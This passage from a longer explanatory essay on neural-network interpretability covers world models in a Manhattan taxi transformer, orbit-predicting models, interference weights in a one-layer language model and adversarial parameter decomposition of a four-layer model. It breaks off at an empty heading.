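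Sharing kernels across squares also leaves fewer weights to read. One set of kernels from 32 channels to 32 others has 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 weights. A layer that connected every channel at every square of a 10×10 board to every other would need 10.24 million, and it could learn a different version of "push right" for each square, much as Othello-GPT has separate rules for separate lines. The Sokoban network's design forces it to use one version everywhere, so the rule's generality is weaker evidence of what training discovered than its content is. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer trained on the same game might learn a different algorithm.

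## The street map inside a Manhattan taxi model

In Sokoban, the same rule for pushing a box right applies on every square. But on a street map, the result of a step north depends on the intersection, so a network that models a city has to learn many separate connections.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether transformers trained on taxi routes learn the street map. They represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each running from one intersection to the next in one of eight compass directions. A training sequence gives a taxi's starting point, its destination, a list of moves such as N or SW, and an end marker. It contains no coordinates and doesn't name the intersections along the way, so the network has to infer the taxi's position, as Othello-GPT has to infer the state of the board.

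Vafa and colleagues trained two networks on shortest routes, one of them with simulated traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks. The dispute is mostly about the random-walk network, which has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and 1.5 billion weights. More than 99% of its predicted moves were legal, meaning a street led in that direction, and a linear probe recovered its current intersection 99% of the time. The researchers nevertheless concluded that their networks were very far from recovering the street map.

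### Testing the map from outside

A model's legal moves are weak evidence that it has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the discs, moves legally in more than 99% of positions. They therefore designed tests that extend beyond the next move.

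The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after either route. To check this, the network generates 30 continuations of one route, and the pair passes only if every move in them also has a probability above 1% after the other route. For the random-walk network, only half the pairs passed.

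The researchers reconstructed a map from the network's routes between 6,400 pairs of points. Whenever a route used a street that doesn't exist, their program added the street that let the route continue correctly for longest. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they instead added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's mistakes, the map was much closer to the real one, which suggested that the network's mistakes weren't just random.

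A third test forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's move with the legal move it rated lowest. These are the shares of routes that stayed valid:

| Moves replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path network | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random-walk network | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

### Reading and editing the taxi's position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that a network can have an accurate map and still make illegal moves if it loses its place. In the random-walk network, they averaged the residual stream over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction for that intersection. On new rides, they took the taxi's position to be the intersection whose average was nearest. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6%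 of intersections.

To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers edited the taxi's position at layer 11. For example, if the taxi was one block south of its destination, the right move was north. They subtracted the direction for that intersection and added the one for an intersection one block west of the destination, where the right move is east. In 93% of 200 such cases, the network chose the right move for the new position. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections.

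The network seems to keep a running estimate of its position rather than replay the whole list of moves each time. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information stored at earlier tokens, the accuracy of their readout fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of about 30 moves. Keeping the last six positions brought it back to 91.7%. Subtracting the directions for the earlier moves left it at 99.0%.

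### Where each street leads

A map also has to specify which intersection each street leads to. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by steering the model. They built a short prompt whose activations were averages over many rides, so that it contained no particular route. They then added the direction for one intersection, fed in a legal move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most at the next token. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

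They also trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, to predict where a move in that direction would take the taxi from its current position. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, including for moves the taxi didn't make.

Steering is more direct evidence of a transition model, because the network itself has to apply the move, whereas a probe might do part of the computation itself. But the two measures moved in opposite directions in a smaller network trained on the same random walks. Over the later part of training, the top-five steering score fell from 59.3% to 32.2%, while the probes' accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. Beckmann and colleagues suspect the steering score fell because the artificial prompt supplies only one earlier position, and they prefer the probes as a measure.

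### A compass for the destination

The network still has to choose among the legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by the direction of the destination, and found a plane in activation space where the angle roughly matches that direction. On new rides, the angle was off by a median of 18.1 degrees. When they changed the angle to point in a direction they chose, the taxi travelled roughly that way.

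Removing the plane left over 99% of moves legal but cut the share of rides reaching a destination 18 to 32 moves away from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane had no effect. The network thus uses mainly the position signal to determine which moves are possible and mainly the compass to select among them.

### How an accurate map produces illegal moves

Beckmann and colleagues found directions for 4,516 intersections, and 90% of the variance among them lies in 244 dimensions. This is superposition, so the directions overlap. On average, each direction is 48.1 degrees from the closest other direction, a cosine similarity of about 0.67. If the true intersection is active at a strength of 450, the closest wrong one reads about 300 even without noise, and noise has to make up the difference of about 150 before the wrong intersection reads higher. At a strength of 240, the difference is only about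 80.

The map-drawing test creates conditions in which the position signal is weak. Its trips started a median of 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in ordinary rides. The signal drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such moments make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the test, but 57.4% of the rides that went wrong through an illegal move went wrong at one of these moments.

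The researchers attributed just over half of the illegal moves to a wrong intersection being the most active. In another 24%, the correct intersection was the most active, but wrong ones were active enough to raise the logit of an illegal move. Most of the rest involved unusually high noise and a separate signal that promotes ending the ride.

Most slips do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. If the taxi can go only north or east, and the most active direction belongs to another intersection with the same two exits, any move that is legal there is also legal at the real intersection. The two intersections typically had exactly the same legal moves when a slip was harmless, while the typical overlap in legal moves was a third when a slip led straight to an illegal move. After a slip, the record of recent positions helps the network return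 to the correct intersection, which it did within five moves in 68% of cases.

Training on next-move prediction may explain this grouping, because knowing the legal moves reduces prediction error even before the network can tell individual intersections apart. Early in the smaller network's training, its activations gave the exact set of legal moves for 98% of intersections but reliably identified only 22% of the intersections.

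### Repairing the position signal

If noise causes the failures, removing it should prevent them. Just before illegal moves, Beckmann and colleagues cleared everything from the position dimensions except the true position's signal. This removed between 63% and 90% of the probability of an illegal move, depending on the kind of failure. They also reran the outside tests while adding the correct intersection's direction after every move. (Their unedited result for detours was 63.1%, somewhat better than the original 51%.)

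| Test | Unedited | Position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Map-drawing routes with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Destination reached despite 75% detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression test passed | 52.4% | 69.1% |

All three results improved, so the weak signal is a cause of the failures. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed with the correct position supplied at every step, so the model may have other faults.

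The compression test is designed to check whether the network recognises that two routes lead to the same place, but the network failed it by making errors on long continuations. In 146 pairs of routes, the activations correctly encoded the shared intersection at the end of both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes the same and moved the destination from at most 4 moves away to more than 60, the pass rate fell from 98% to 17%.

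### What remains of the criticism

Faulty routes are therefore not enough to show that a network has a faulty map, since a network with a good map can produce the same routes if it loses track of its position. But tracking position means computing the next intersection from the current one and the move, which is what a transition model does. If the network does this badly on unusual routes, part of its world model in the stronger sense is unreliable, however accurately it represents the intersections.

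The criticism is also better supported for the two networks trained on shortest routes. The averaging method reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other, and the street probes were right at most 23.5% of the time. Both networks had a working compass, which may have let them head for the destination without a dependable map.

The training data and the training objective both matter. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained smaller networks on the same random walks, with six passes through the data instead of one. In Beckmann and colleagues' version of the map-drawing test, one of these networks made an illegal move on 3.3% of rides, compared with 8.5% for the large network. Teoh and colleagues trained another to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next move,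 in effect training a transition model directly. It made an illegal move on 2.7% of rides, and its street probes were right 94.8% of the time, the best result of any network tested.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Another way to test for a world model is to see whether a network can apply what it learned to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

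The force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe them, they got a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a model that received the true state. This is a stronger challenge than the taxi routes, because the network failed to apply what it had learned to a closely related question.

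*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found a possible cause in the network's weights. The network has a separate token for each of 7,000 intervals along each axis, and nothing in the input indicates which intervals are adjacent. The best linear readout of the coordinates from the token embeddings had an R² of only 0.86. It turned a circular orbit into a fuzzy cloud of points, which would make distances hard to calculate.

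Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simpler orbits, with coordinates given as numbers instead of tokens. When a network was given 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it was given only two, the reverse was true. The networks given more positions predicted more accurately. A network can therefore predict orbits from their shape, as Kepler did, without representing the force, so failing to find Newton's law in a network doesn't show that it has no model of orbits. But these probes were run on simpler networks and don't show that the original network used ellipses.

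Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned Othello networks to output the board. The predicted board was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real one, and they concluded that such networks group positions by legal moves. The taxi network groups intersections by legal moves too, yet its activations distinguish nearly all of them, so a network can group this way and still have a detailed map.

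### What a reading of the weights would have to show

Almost all the evidence about the taxi network comes from its routes or its activations. Beckmann and colleagues came closest to reading the weights. They averaged the layer 31 activations for each intersection and passed the averages directly through the final rescaling and the unembedding. This gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections, but they still had to run the network to get the averages.

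To read the street map from the weights, researchers would have to identify the attention heads that fetch recent positions and the matrices that combine a position with a move. Like Othello-GPT, this network has too few layers to work through the moves one at a time, so they would also have to explain how layer 18 usually contains the right position even after 60 moves.

It is also unknown whether the weights store each street separately or use a more compact rule, such as a shift in coordinates that works for many blocks. A linear readout of the intersection directions gives latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988, so a partly geometric rule is possible, but nobody has shown that the network updates its position this way.

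Superposition would make either kind of rule hard to recognise. Suppose the update used just one matrix for each of the eight moves. If each matrix were written as a table with a row and a column for every intersection, the eight tables would have about 163 million entries, of which at most 9,846 would represent real streets. Many of the others would not be zero, because the directions overlap. Someone without a map of Manhattan would have to work out which large entries were streets and which were interference weights.

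## Misleading weights in a one-layer language model

Researchers would have to rewrite the taxi network's weights as connections between intersections before they could separate real streets from interference weights, and nobody has done this. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did the equivalent for a one-layer language model, which is small enough that they could write out every direct connection between its parts and estimate how much each one matters. Some of the largest connections made the model's predictions worse.

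### How one useful connection creates eight others

As with the five arrows earlier, features that share too few dimensions get unwanted virtual weights between them. Three unrelated features, A, B and C, fit into two dimensions as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

```
A = (1, 0)     B = (−0.5, 0.87)     C = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

One matrix writes the features into this space, and its transpose reads them out again. The product of the two is a table of virtual weights:

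| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The network needs only the three entries of 1. The six entries of −0.5 are interference weights, which cause errors when two features are on together. If A and B are both on at strength 1, each comes out at 0.5.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Chris Olah pointed out that the same thing happens to connections between layers, and called it weight superposition. Suppose the next layer has features P, Q and R at the same three angles, and the only connection the network needs is from A to P, with weight 1. The virtual weight from any feature X to any feature Y is then (X·A)(P·Y):

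| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To P | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To Q | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| To R | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One useful connection has produced eight useless ones. For example, the weight from B to Q is 0.25, even though neither B nor Q is related to A or P.

These by-products can also help. If the network must also connect B to Q and C to R, each of the three useful connections adds 0.25 to the other two, so all three weights become 1.5. The six unwanted weights become −0.75.

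### Earlier signs of the problem

Readers can't always avoid interference weights by skipping small entries. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network to imitate a known table of connections between 128 features while passing everything through 16 dimensions. Because they had written the table themselves, they could compare it with the virtual weights, and they found that the sizes of real and interference weights overlapped heavily.

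Olah and colleagues also trained a simpler network twice, from different random starts. The real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. They call all of this preliminary and ask readers to place little confidence in it.

Their note defines interference weights in two ways. Under the first definition, interference is the difference between a weight and the ideal weight it stands for, so 0.5 of each 1.5 in the example above would count as interference. The second is based on how removing a weight changes the loss, so the whole 1.5 would count as real if removing it made the predictions worse. Turner and colleagues use the second definition.

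Researchers at Anthropic had already found the problem in larger models. In 2025 they studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They used a transcoder, a second network that imitates the feed-forward blocks using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the 18-layer model, one feature promoted the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Even among the largest millionth of the positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

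The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

```
score(i → j) = V(i → j) · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]
```

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the features' activations and E is an average over text. With this score, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. But some tiny weights also got high scores, which suggests that the ranking came largely from the activations. The score also handles inhibition badly, because if one feature keeps another switched off, the two are rarely active together.

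The second remedy was to study one narrow subject. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were connected to features for sums ending in 5. This works once someone has chosen a subject, but it doesn't show which weights matter across everything the model does.

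### One layer written out in full

Turner and colleagues' model has a residual stream of 256 numbers, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and about 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, using a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and texts of up to 1,024 tokens.

Unlike most transformers, the model has no normalisation layers to rescale the residual stream, so every direct connection is a fixed product of matrices and the virtual weights are exact. The individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced them with a transcoder that has 4,096 features. That left six kinds of connection:

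| From | To | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Logit, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 = 21.0 million |
| Token or position | Logit, through an attention head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 = 83.9 million |
| Token or position | Feature, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 = 21.0 million |
| Token or position | Feature, through an attention head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 = 83.9 million |
| Feature | Logit | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million |
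| Token or position | Token or position, as an attention score | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 = 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, they give the same output as the original model. The researchers didn't score that correction.

### What follows "IN"

The training text includes paper titles in capitals, and the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a chemical that carries signals between nerves and muscles. After the token "IN", the model's top prediction is "E".

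Three paths contribute to that prediction. The direct path from the current token scores "Mrs" highest, the attention heads "ely", and the feed-forward block "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

The direct path from "IN" has one virtual weight for each possible next token. The largest raises the logit of "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Someone who read only the weights would wrongly conclude that the model had learned that "utions" is likely to follow "IN".

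This example is stronger evidence than an odd connection between two transcoder features, which might mean that somebody had misunderstood one of them. "IN" and "utions" are entries in the model's vocabulary, so their meaning isn't in doubt.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score virtual weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much a weight changes the model's predicted probabilities, whether for better or worse. Let p be those probabilities and a the list of amounts that the weight adds to each logit. Then

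```
effectiveness = ½·E[aᵀFa] = ½·E[Varₚ(a)],    F = diag(p) − ppᵀ
```

where E is an average over text and Varₚ(a) is the variance of the entries of a, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight.

For a weight w that leads directly to one logit, the formula reduces to

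```
effectiveness = ½·w²·E[s²·p(1 − p)]
```

where s is the activity of the source (1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise, in the case of a direct connection from a token) and p is the probability of the target. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if the model never considers its target plausible when the source is active.

*Helpfulness* is the average change in loss when the weight is removed. It is positive if removing the weight makes predictions worse. For the same kind of weight, it is

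```
helpfulness = E[log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + s·w·(1 if the target comes next, else 0)]
```

Here is how the two scores would work for two connections from "IN", with invented numbers and averaging only over places where "IN" occurs:

| Weight | Probability of the target | How often the target comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001 | Never | 0.00045 | −0.000095 |
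| 1 | 0.2 | 20% of the time | 0.08 | 0.065 |

The first weight is three times as large as the second, but its effectiveness is almost 180 times smaller. The second weight helps only on average. Removing it would raise the loss by 0.865 when its target comes next and lower the loss by 0.135 otherwise.

Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether a weight helps overall. With the formula above, the calculation takes little compute for the three kinds of connection that lead to logits. For the other three, the researchers had to work out how removing a weight affects the rest of the model, so they measured helpfulness across the whole model only for random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

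Effectiveness takes much less computation. For connections to logits, the average in the formula doesn't contain w, so the researchers can collect it for every pair of source and target as they run the model, then multiply by w²/2 at the end. A single pass through about 537 million tokens scored all 331 million weights. But Turner and colleagues say neither score scales well to the largest models, except perhaps for connections to logits.

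Both scores also require running the model on text, which gives up some of the advantage of reading weights. A connection that is useless on the training data might still matter on an unusual input. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They think AI alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but say this assumption needs serious scrutiny.

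### When size misleads

The direct connection from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective direct connections from "IN". Sorting these connections by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the others near the top also lead to plausible continuations in capitals. The sizes of the weights don't reflect these differences. The median weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is 1/10,000 of the maximum.

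But some large weights are informative. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its largest negative weights suppress tokens in the Latin alphabet. Sorting these weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes their order.

Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some of the most harmful weights are also quite effective and stay mixed in with helpful ones.

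A third feature shows that the largest positive weights can be misleading. It responds strongly to the line breaks in lists of declarations in computer code and only weakly to some spaces, but its direct weight from the line-break token is small, though positive. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which wrongly suggests that it detects where a token is. The positions also reach the feature through the attention heads, where they have almost exactly the opposite effect. The combined effect is nearly constant and never more than about 30% of what is needed to switch the feature on.

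The most effective direct weights, which include strongly negative weights from space tokens, suggested a better explanation. Attention to nearby tokens such as "public" and ");" gives the feature evidence that the text is code, about equally at line breaks and spaces. The negative weights then keep the feature off at spaces. The scores alone were not enough to show this, so the researchers also compared the feature's inputs on 271 passages of text.

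### How many weights matter

Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the whole model, from the least effective to the most effective. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective were all helpful, and for each kind of connection, the most effective helpful weight in the sample was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense, because training corrects a harmful weight much more strongly if the weight has a large effect on the output.

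The researchers then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. The loss before any removal was 3.38 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms), and guessing at random among the 4,096 tokens would give 8.32.

| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
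| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level. So effectiveness does identify many connections that the model doesn't need, at least on text like its training data. But 50 million weights is still about 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original has parameters, made predictions much worse. These removals also don't make the model itself smaller. Each virtual weight is a product of matrices that it shares with many others, so no edit to the original parameters removes just one.

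A better score might pick out a smaller set, but probably not a much smaller one. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and about 13% had no effect. Many of the positive values were too small to distinguish from zero, but the clearly positive ones still made up tens of percent of the weights, or tens of millions across the model.

Those figures include every helpful weight, however small its contribution. In the same sample, 2.43% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, which would be about 8 million weights in the whole model. Accounting for 99% took 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million. The 90% figure is the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to read the model, but it comes from adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time. Removing most of the weights at once could do more damage than the sum suggests.

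### A better set of units

Turner and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the choice of units. The same model can have many important connections between tokens and features when described in one set of units, but few in another. For example, the transition matrix for the ring of rooms had four nonzero entries in one set of coordinates and sixteen in another.

Suppose 300 of the model's tokens are fragments in capitals, and the model has learned that one such fragment tends to follow another. This rule takes up 90,000 direct weights from tokens to logits, one for each ordered pair of fragments, and each might be helpful. With one unit for "the current token is in capitals" and another for "the next token is in capitals", the rule would need one weight between the units and 600 to connect them to their tokens. The researchers suggest that grouping tokens by language or part of speech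 might allow a similarly simplified description of the model, but they haven't found one.

Several of the transcoder's features respond to more than one thing, and the four attention heads probably do too. Better features might therefore remove some of the connections that now look necessary. Researchers could compare different sets of units by effectiveness and helpfulness, since in a good set most weights would be useless and the few others would be worth reading.

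Other researchers look for better units in the weights themselves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) splits a trained model's weight matrices into simpler parts. Another approach keeps most weights at zero during training. Splitting the matrices doesn't remove interference by itself, because the parts still have to pass information through the residual stream. Turner and colleagues expect the virtual weights between such parts to include the same kind of misleading connections.

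## Splitting the weights of a four-layer language model into parts

Turner and colleagues' one-layer model had tens of millions of helpful connections between tokens and features, and they suspected that better units would leave fewer connections to read. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for better units inside the weight matrices. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each matrix of a trained network into simple pieces, and any one input should need only a few of them. They used it on a four-layer language model trained on ordinary text.

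### One piece for each step round the ring

Each piece is a rank-one matrix UVᵀ, the product of a column of numbers U and a row of numbers Vᵀ. Multiplying this matrix by an input x gives U(V·x), a multiple of U whose size depends on how far x points along V. Bushnaq and colleagues call such a piece a parameter subcomponent.

The transition matrix for the four rooms in a ring is the sum of four subcomponents, one for each step. This is also true in the rotated coordinates, where the sixteen numbers looked meaningless. There, the subcomponent for the step from room 0 to room 1 is

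```
V = ( 0.2, 0.4, 0.4,  0.8)     the vector for room 0
U = (−0.4, 0.2, 0.8, −0.4)     the vector for room 1
```

When the walker is in room 0, V·x is 1 for this subcomponent and 0 for the other three, so deleting those three wouldn't change the next room. There are infinitely many other ways to write the same matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, but in most of them several pieces contribute in every room. A search for the split that needs the fewest pieces per input would therefore find the four steps despite the rotation, though someone would still have to work out which room each V represents.

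Parameter decomposition can split a matrix into more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which makes the method suitable for superposition. A singular value decomposition of a matrix that represents five features in two dimensions gives at most two pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, show that parameter decomposition finds five subcomponents in a toy network of this kind, one for each feature.

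### Removing the rest in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as

```
W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ
```

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. A second network takes in the model's activations on a text and gives every subcomponent a causal importance g at every token position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that it doesn't. Training adjusts the subcomponents and this second network together.

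To test the values of g, the training program multiplies each subcomponent by a strength

```
m = g + (1 − g)·r,     r between 0 and 1
```

A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The output should stay nearly the same for every choice of the r's. The leftover Δ always has g = 0, so the model should work without it too.

It would be simpler to remove everything with g = 0 at once and compare the outputs, but that test is too weak. Suppose that on some text subcomponent A raises the logit of "cat" by 5 and subcomponent B lowers it by 5:

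| Strength of A | Strength of B | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1 | 0 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −2.5 |

Removing both together changes nothing, so the weak test would allow g = 0 for both. Suppose the model needs A but not B for a second text. Anyone who combined the explanations of the two texts would keep A and drop B, making the output for the first text wrong by 5 logits. The stricter test forces g = 1 for both on the first text.

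Even a lookup table would pass the weak test. It would have a separate component for each training text, built to give the right output on that text and marked as unneeded on all others. Removing all the unneeded components together would give a perfect score, even though the components had nothing to do with how the model computes its output. The stricter test sometimes leaves unneeded components on, and they would spoil the output.

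Nobody can try every combination, so the training loss uses two samples of them. It has five terms:

```
L = 0.5·L_adversarial + 0.5·L_random
    + 0.0002·L_importance + 0.0001·L_frequency + 10⁷·L_leftover

L_importance = (1/N)·Σ s_c
L_frequency  = (1/N)·Σ s_c·log₂(1 + s_c),     s_c = Σ gᵖ over N positions
```

L_random is the KL divergence between the original output and the output with random r's. L_adversarial is the same divergence with the r's optimised to maximise it. L_importance penalises every use of a subcomponent. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings s_c closer to a count of the positions that need subcomponent c. L_leftover is the average squared entry of Δ.

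L_frequency discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. A subcomponent needed at four positions adds 4·log₂5, or about 9.3, to the sum, while two subcomponents needed at two positions each add a total of only about 6.3. L_importance is the same in both cases, so without L_frequency there would be no reason to separate the jobs.

### From toy networks to a language model

Several of the same researchers proposed the approach in January 2025 under the name attribution-based parameter decomposition. In that version, each part was a full set of weights for the whole network, so a hundred parts took a hundred times the network's memory. Later that year, a stochastic version introduced rank-one pieces and random strengths. It was initially tested mainly on toy networks. Christensen and Riggs used it to find induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in a small transformer.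 They also applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small.

The 2026 version mainly adds L_adversarial and L_frequency. Without L_adversarial, Bushnaq and colleagues could make the output worse than random guessing by choosing certain strengths for the supposedly unneeded parts.

Their model has 67 million parameters and was trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of web text, papers and code. They decomposed 24 of its matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, and left the embedding and unembedding whole. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and training left about 10,000 in use. On average, a token position needs 205 of them, or 2.1% of those in use.

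This doesn't make the whole model much shorter to write down. Each subcomponent consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so the ones in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. But a reader has much less to consider at one position, since 205 subcomponents contain at most 787,000 numbers.

The number of subcomponents in use also seems to depend more on the model than on the experimenter's settings. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. By a slightly different count, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use every time. Transcoders used nearly all the features they were given, partly by splitting broad features into narrower ones. When the researchers compared a 4,000-feature transcoder with a 32,000-feature one, 57% of the smaller one's features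 had several close matches in the larger. When they compared the smallest and largest decompositions, 2.7% of the smaller one's subcomponents did.

### Attention to recent tokens

Splitting the query and key matrices also splits the attention score. If x is the residual-stream vector at the current position and y is the one at an earlier position, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent together add

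```
(V_q·x) · (U_qᵀ R U_k) · (V_k·y)
```

to a head's score. R is a fixed rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. The middle factor comes from the weights alone, so it can show how strongly the pair acts at each distance before anyone runs a text. Activations are needed only to settle the usual signs of the other two factors.

In the second layer, the model needs one pair's query subcomponent at 96.7% of positions and its key subcomponent at 99.8%. The pair's middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, which suggests that the pair directs attention to recent tokens. To test this, the researchers removed the query subcomponent, and attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect.

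One of the six heads gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Researchers would normally call it the "previous-token head", but that label would hide the other heads' role. Here an experiment confirmed a prediction made from the weights. It is less clear what information the heads pass along. They seem to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, but the evidence for this is weak.

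Another query subcomponent in the same layer responds to nearly all verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it matters mostly when they follow "it" or "there", because the key subcomponents it pairs with respond to those words. This is a crude way to detect phrases such as "it is", since a verb can also draw attention to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Closing an angle bracket

Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues recalculated the causal importances for this one prediction, again with adversarial strengths, and were left with 158 subcomponents.

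In the second layer, the pair for recent tokens carries information from "<" to "v", helped by another key subcomponent that responds to punctuation and brackets. One of the resulting outputs is active mainly while a "<" remains open. In the third layer, this output contributes to a more specific query that matches opening brackets and quotation marks, and attention then brings in more information about the kind of bracket. Feed-forward subcomponents in the third and fourth layers raise the logit of ">".

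Removing parts of this route from the original model supports most of the description:

| Subcomponents removed | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Attention outputs at "v", second layer | 0.015 |
| Attention outputs at "v", third layer | 0.02 |
| Attention outputs at "v", fourth layer (all but one) | 0.498 |
| Main feed-forward subcomponent, third layer | 0.243 |
| Main feed-forward subcomponent, fourth layer | 0.158 |
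| Both feed-forward subcomponents | 0.046 |

Removing the third layer's attention outputs raises the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still tends to close a bracket, but it no longer favours the right kind.

The weak test gives a much simpler diagram. When the researchers required only that the unneeded subcomponents could be removed together, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict ">". That prediction failed completely when the strengths were chosen adversarially.

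The same pattern appeared with "The princess lost her crown". Six subcomponents formed two routes, one carrying the information that "princess" is female and the other raising the probability of pronouns after "lost". With only these six, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. Four steps of adversarial search reduced it to less than 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents, found with the stricter test, kept it at 0.443. The six are sufficient to produce the word, but the model's actual calculation also involves many parts that suppress other predictions.

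Even the larger diagrams are incomplete. The researchers estimated the links between subcomponents from gradients on a single prompt, so each link measures only how strongly one subcomponent influences another on that prompt. The links don't give the function that turns one activation into the next, so nobody could use the diagram to compute the model's output without the model.

### Surprised faces

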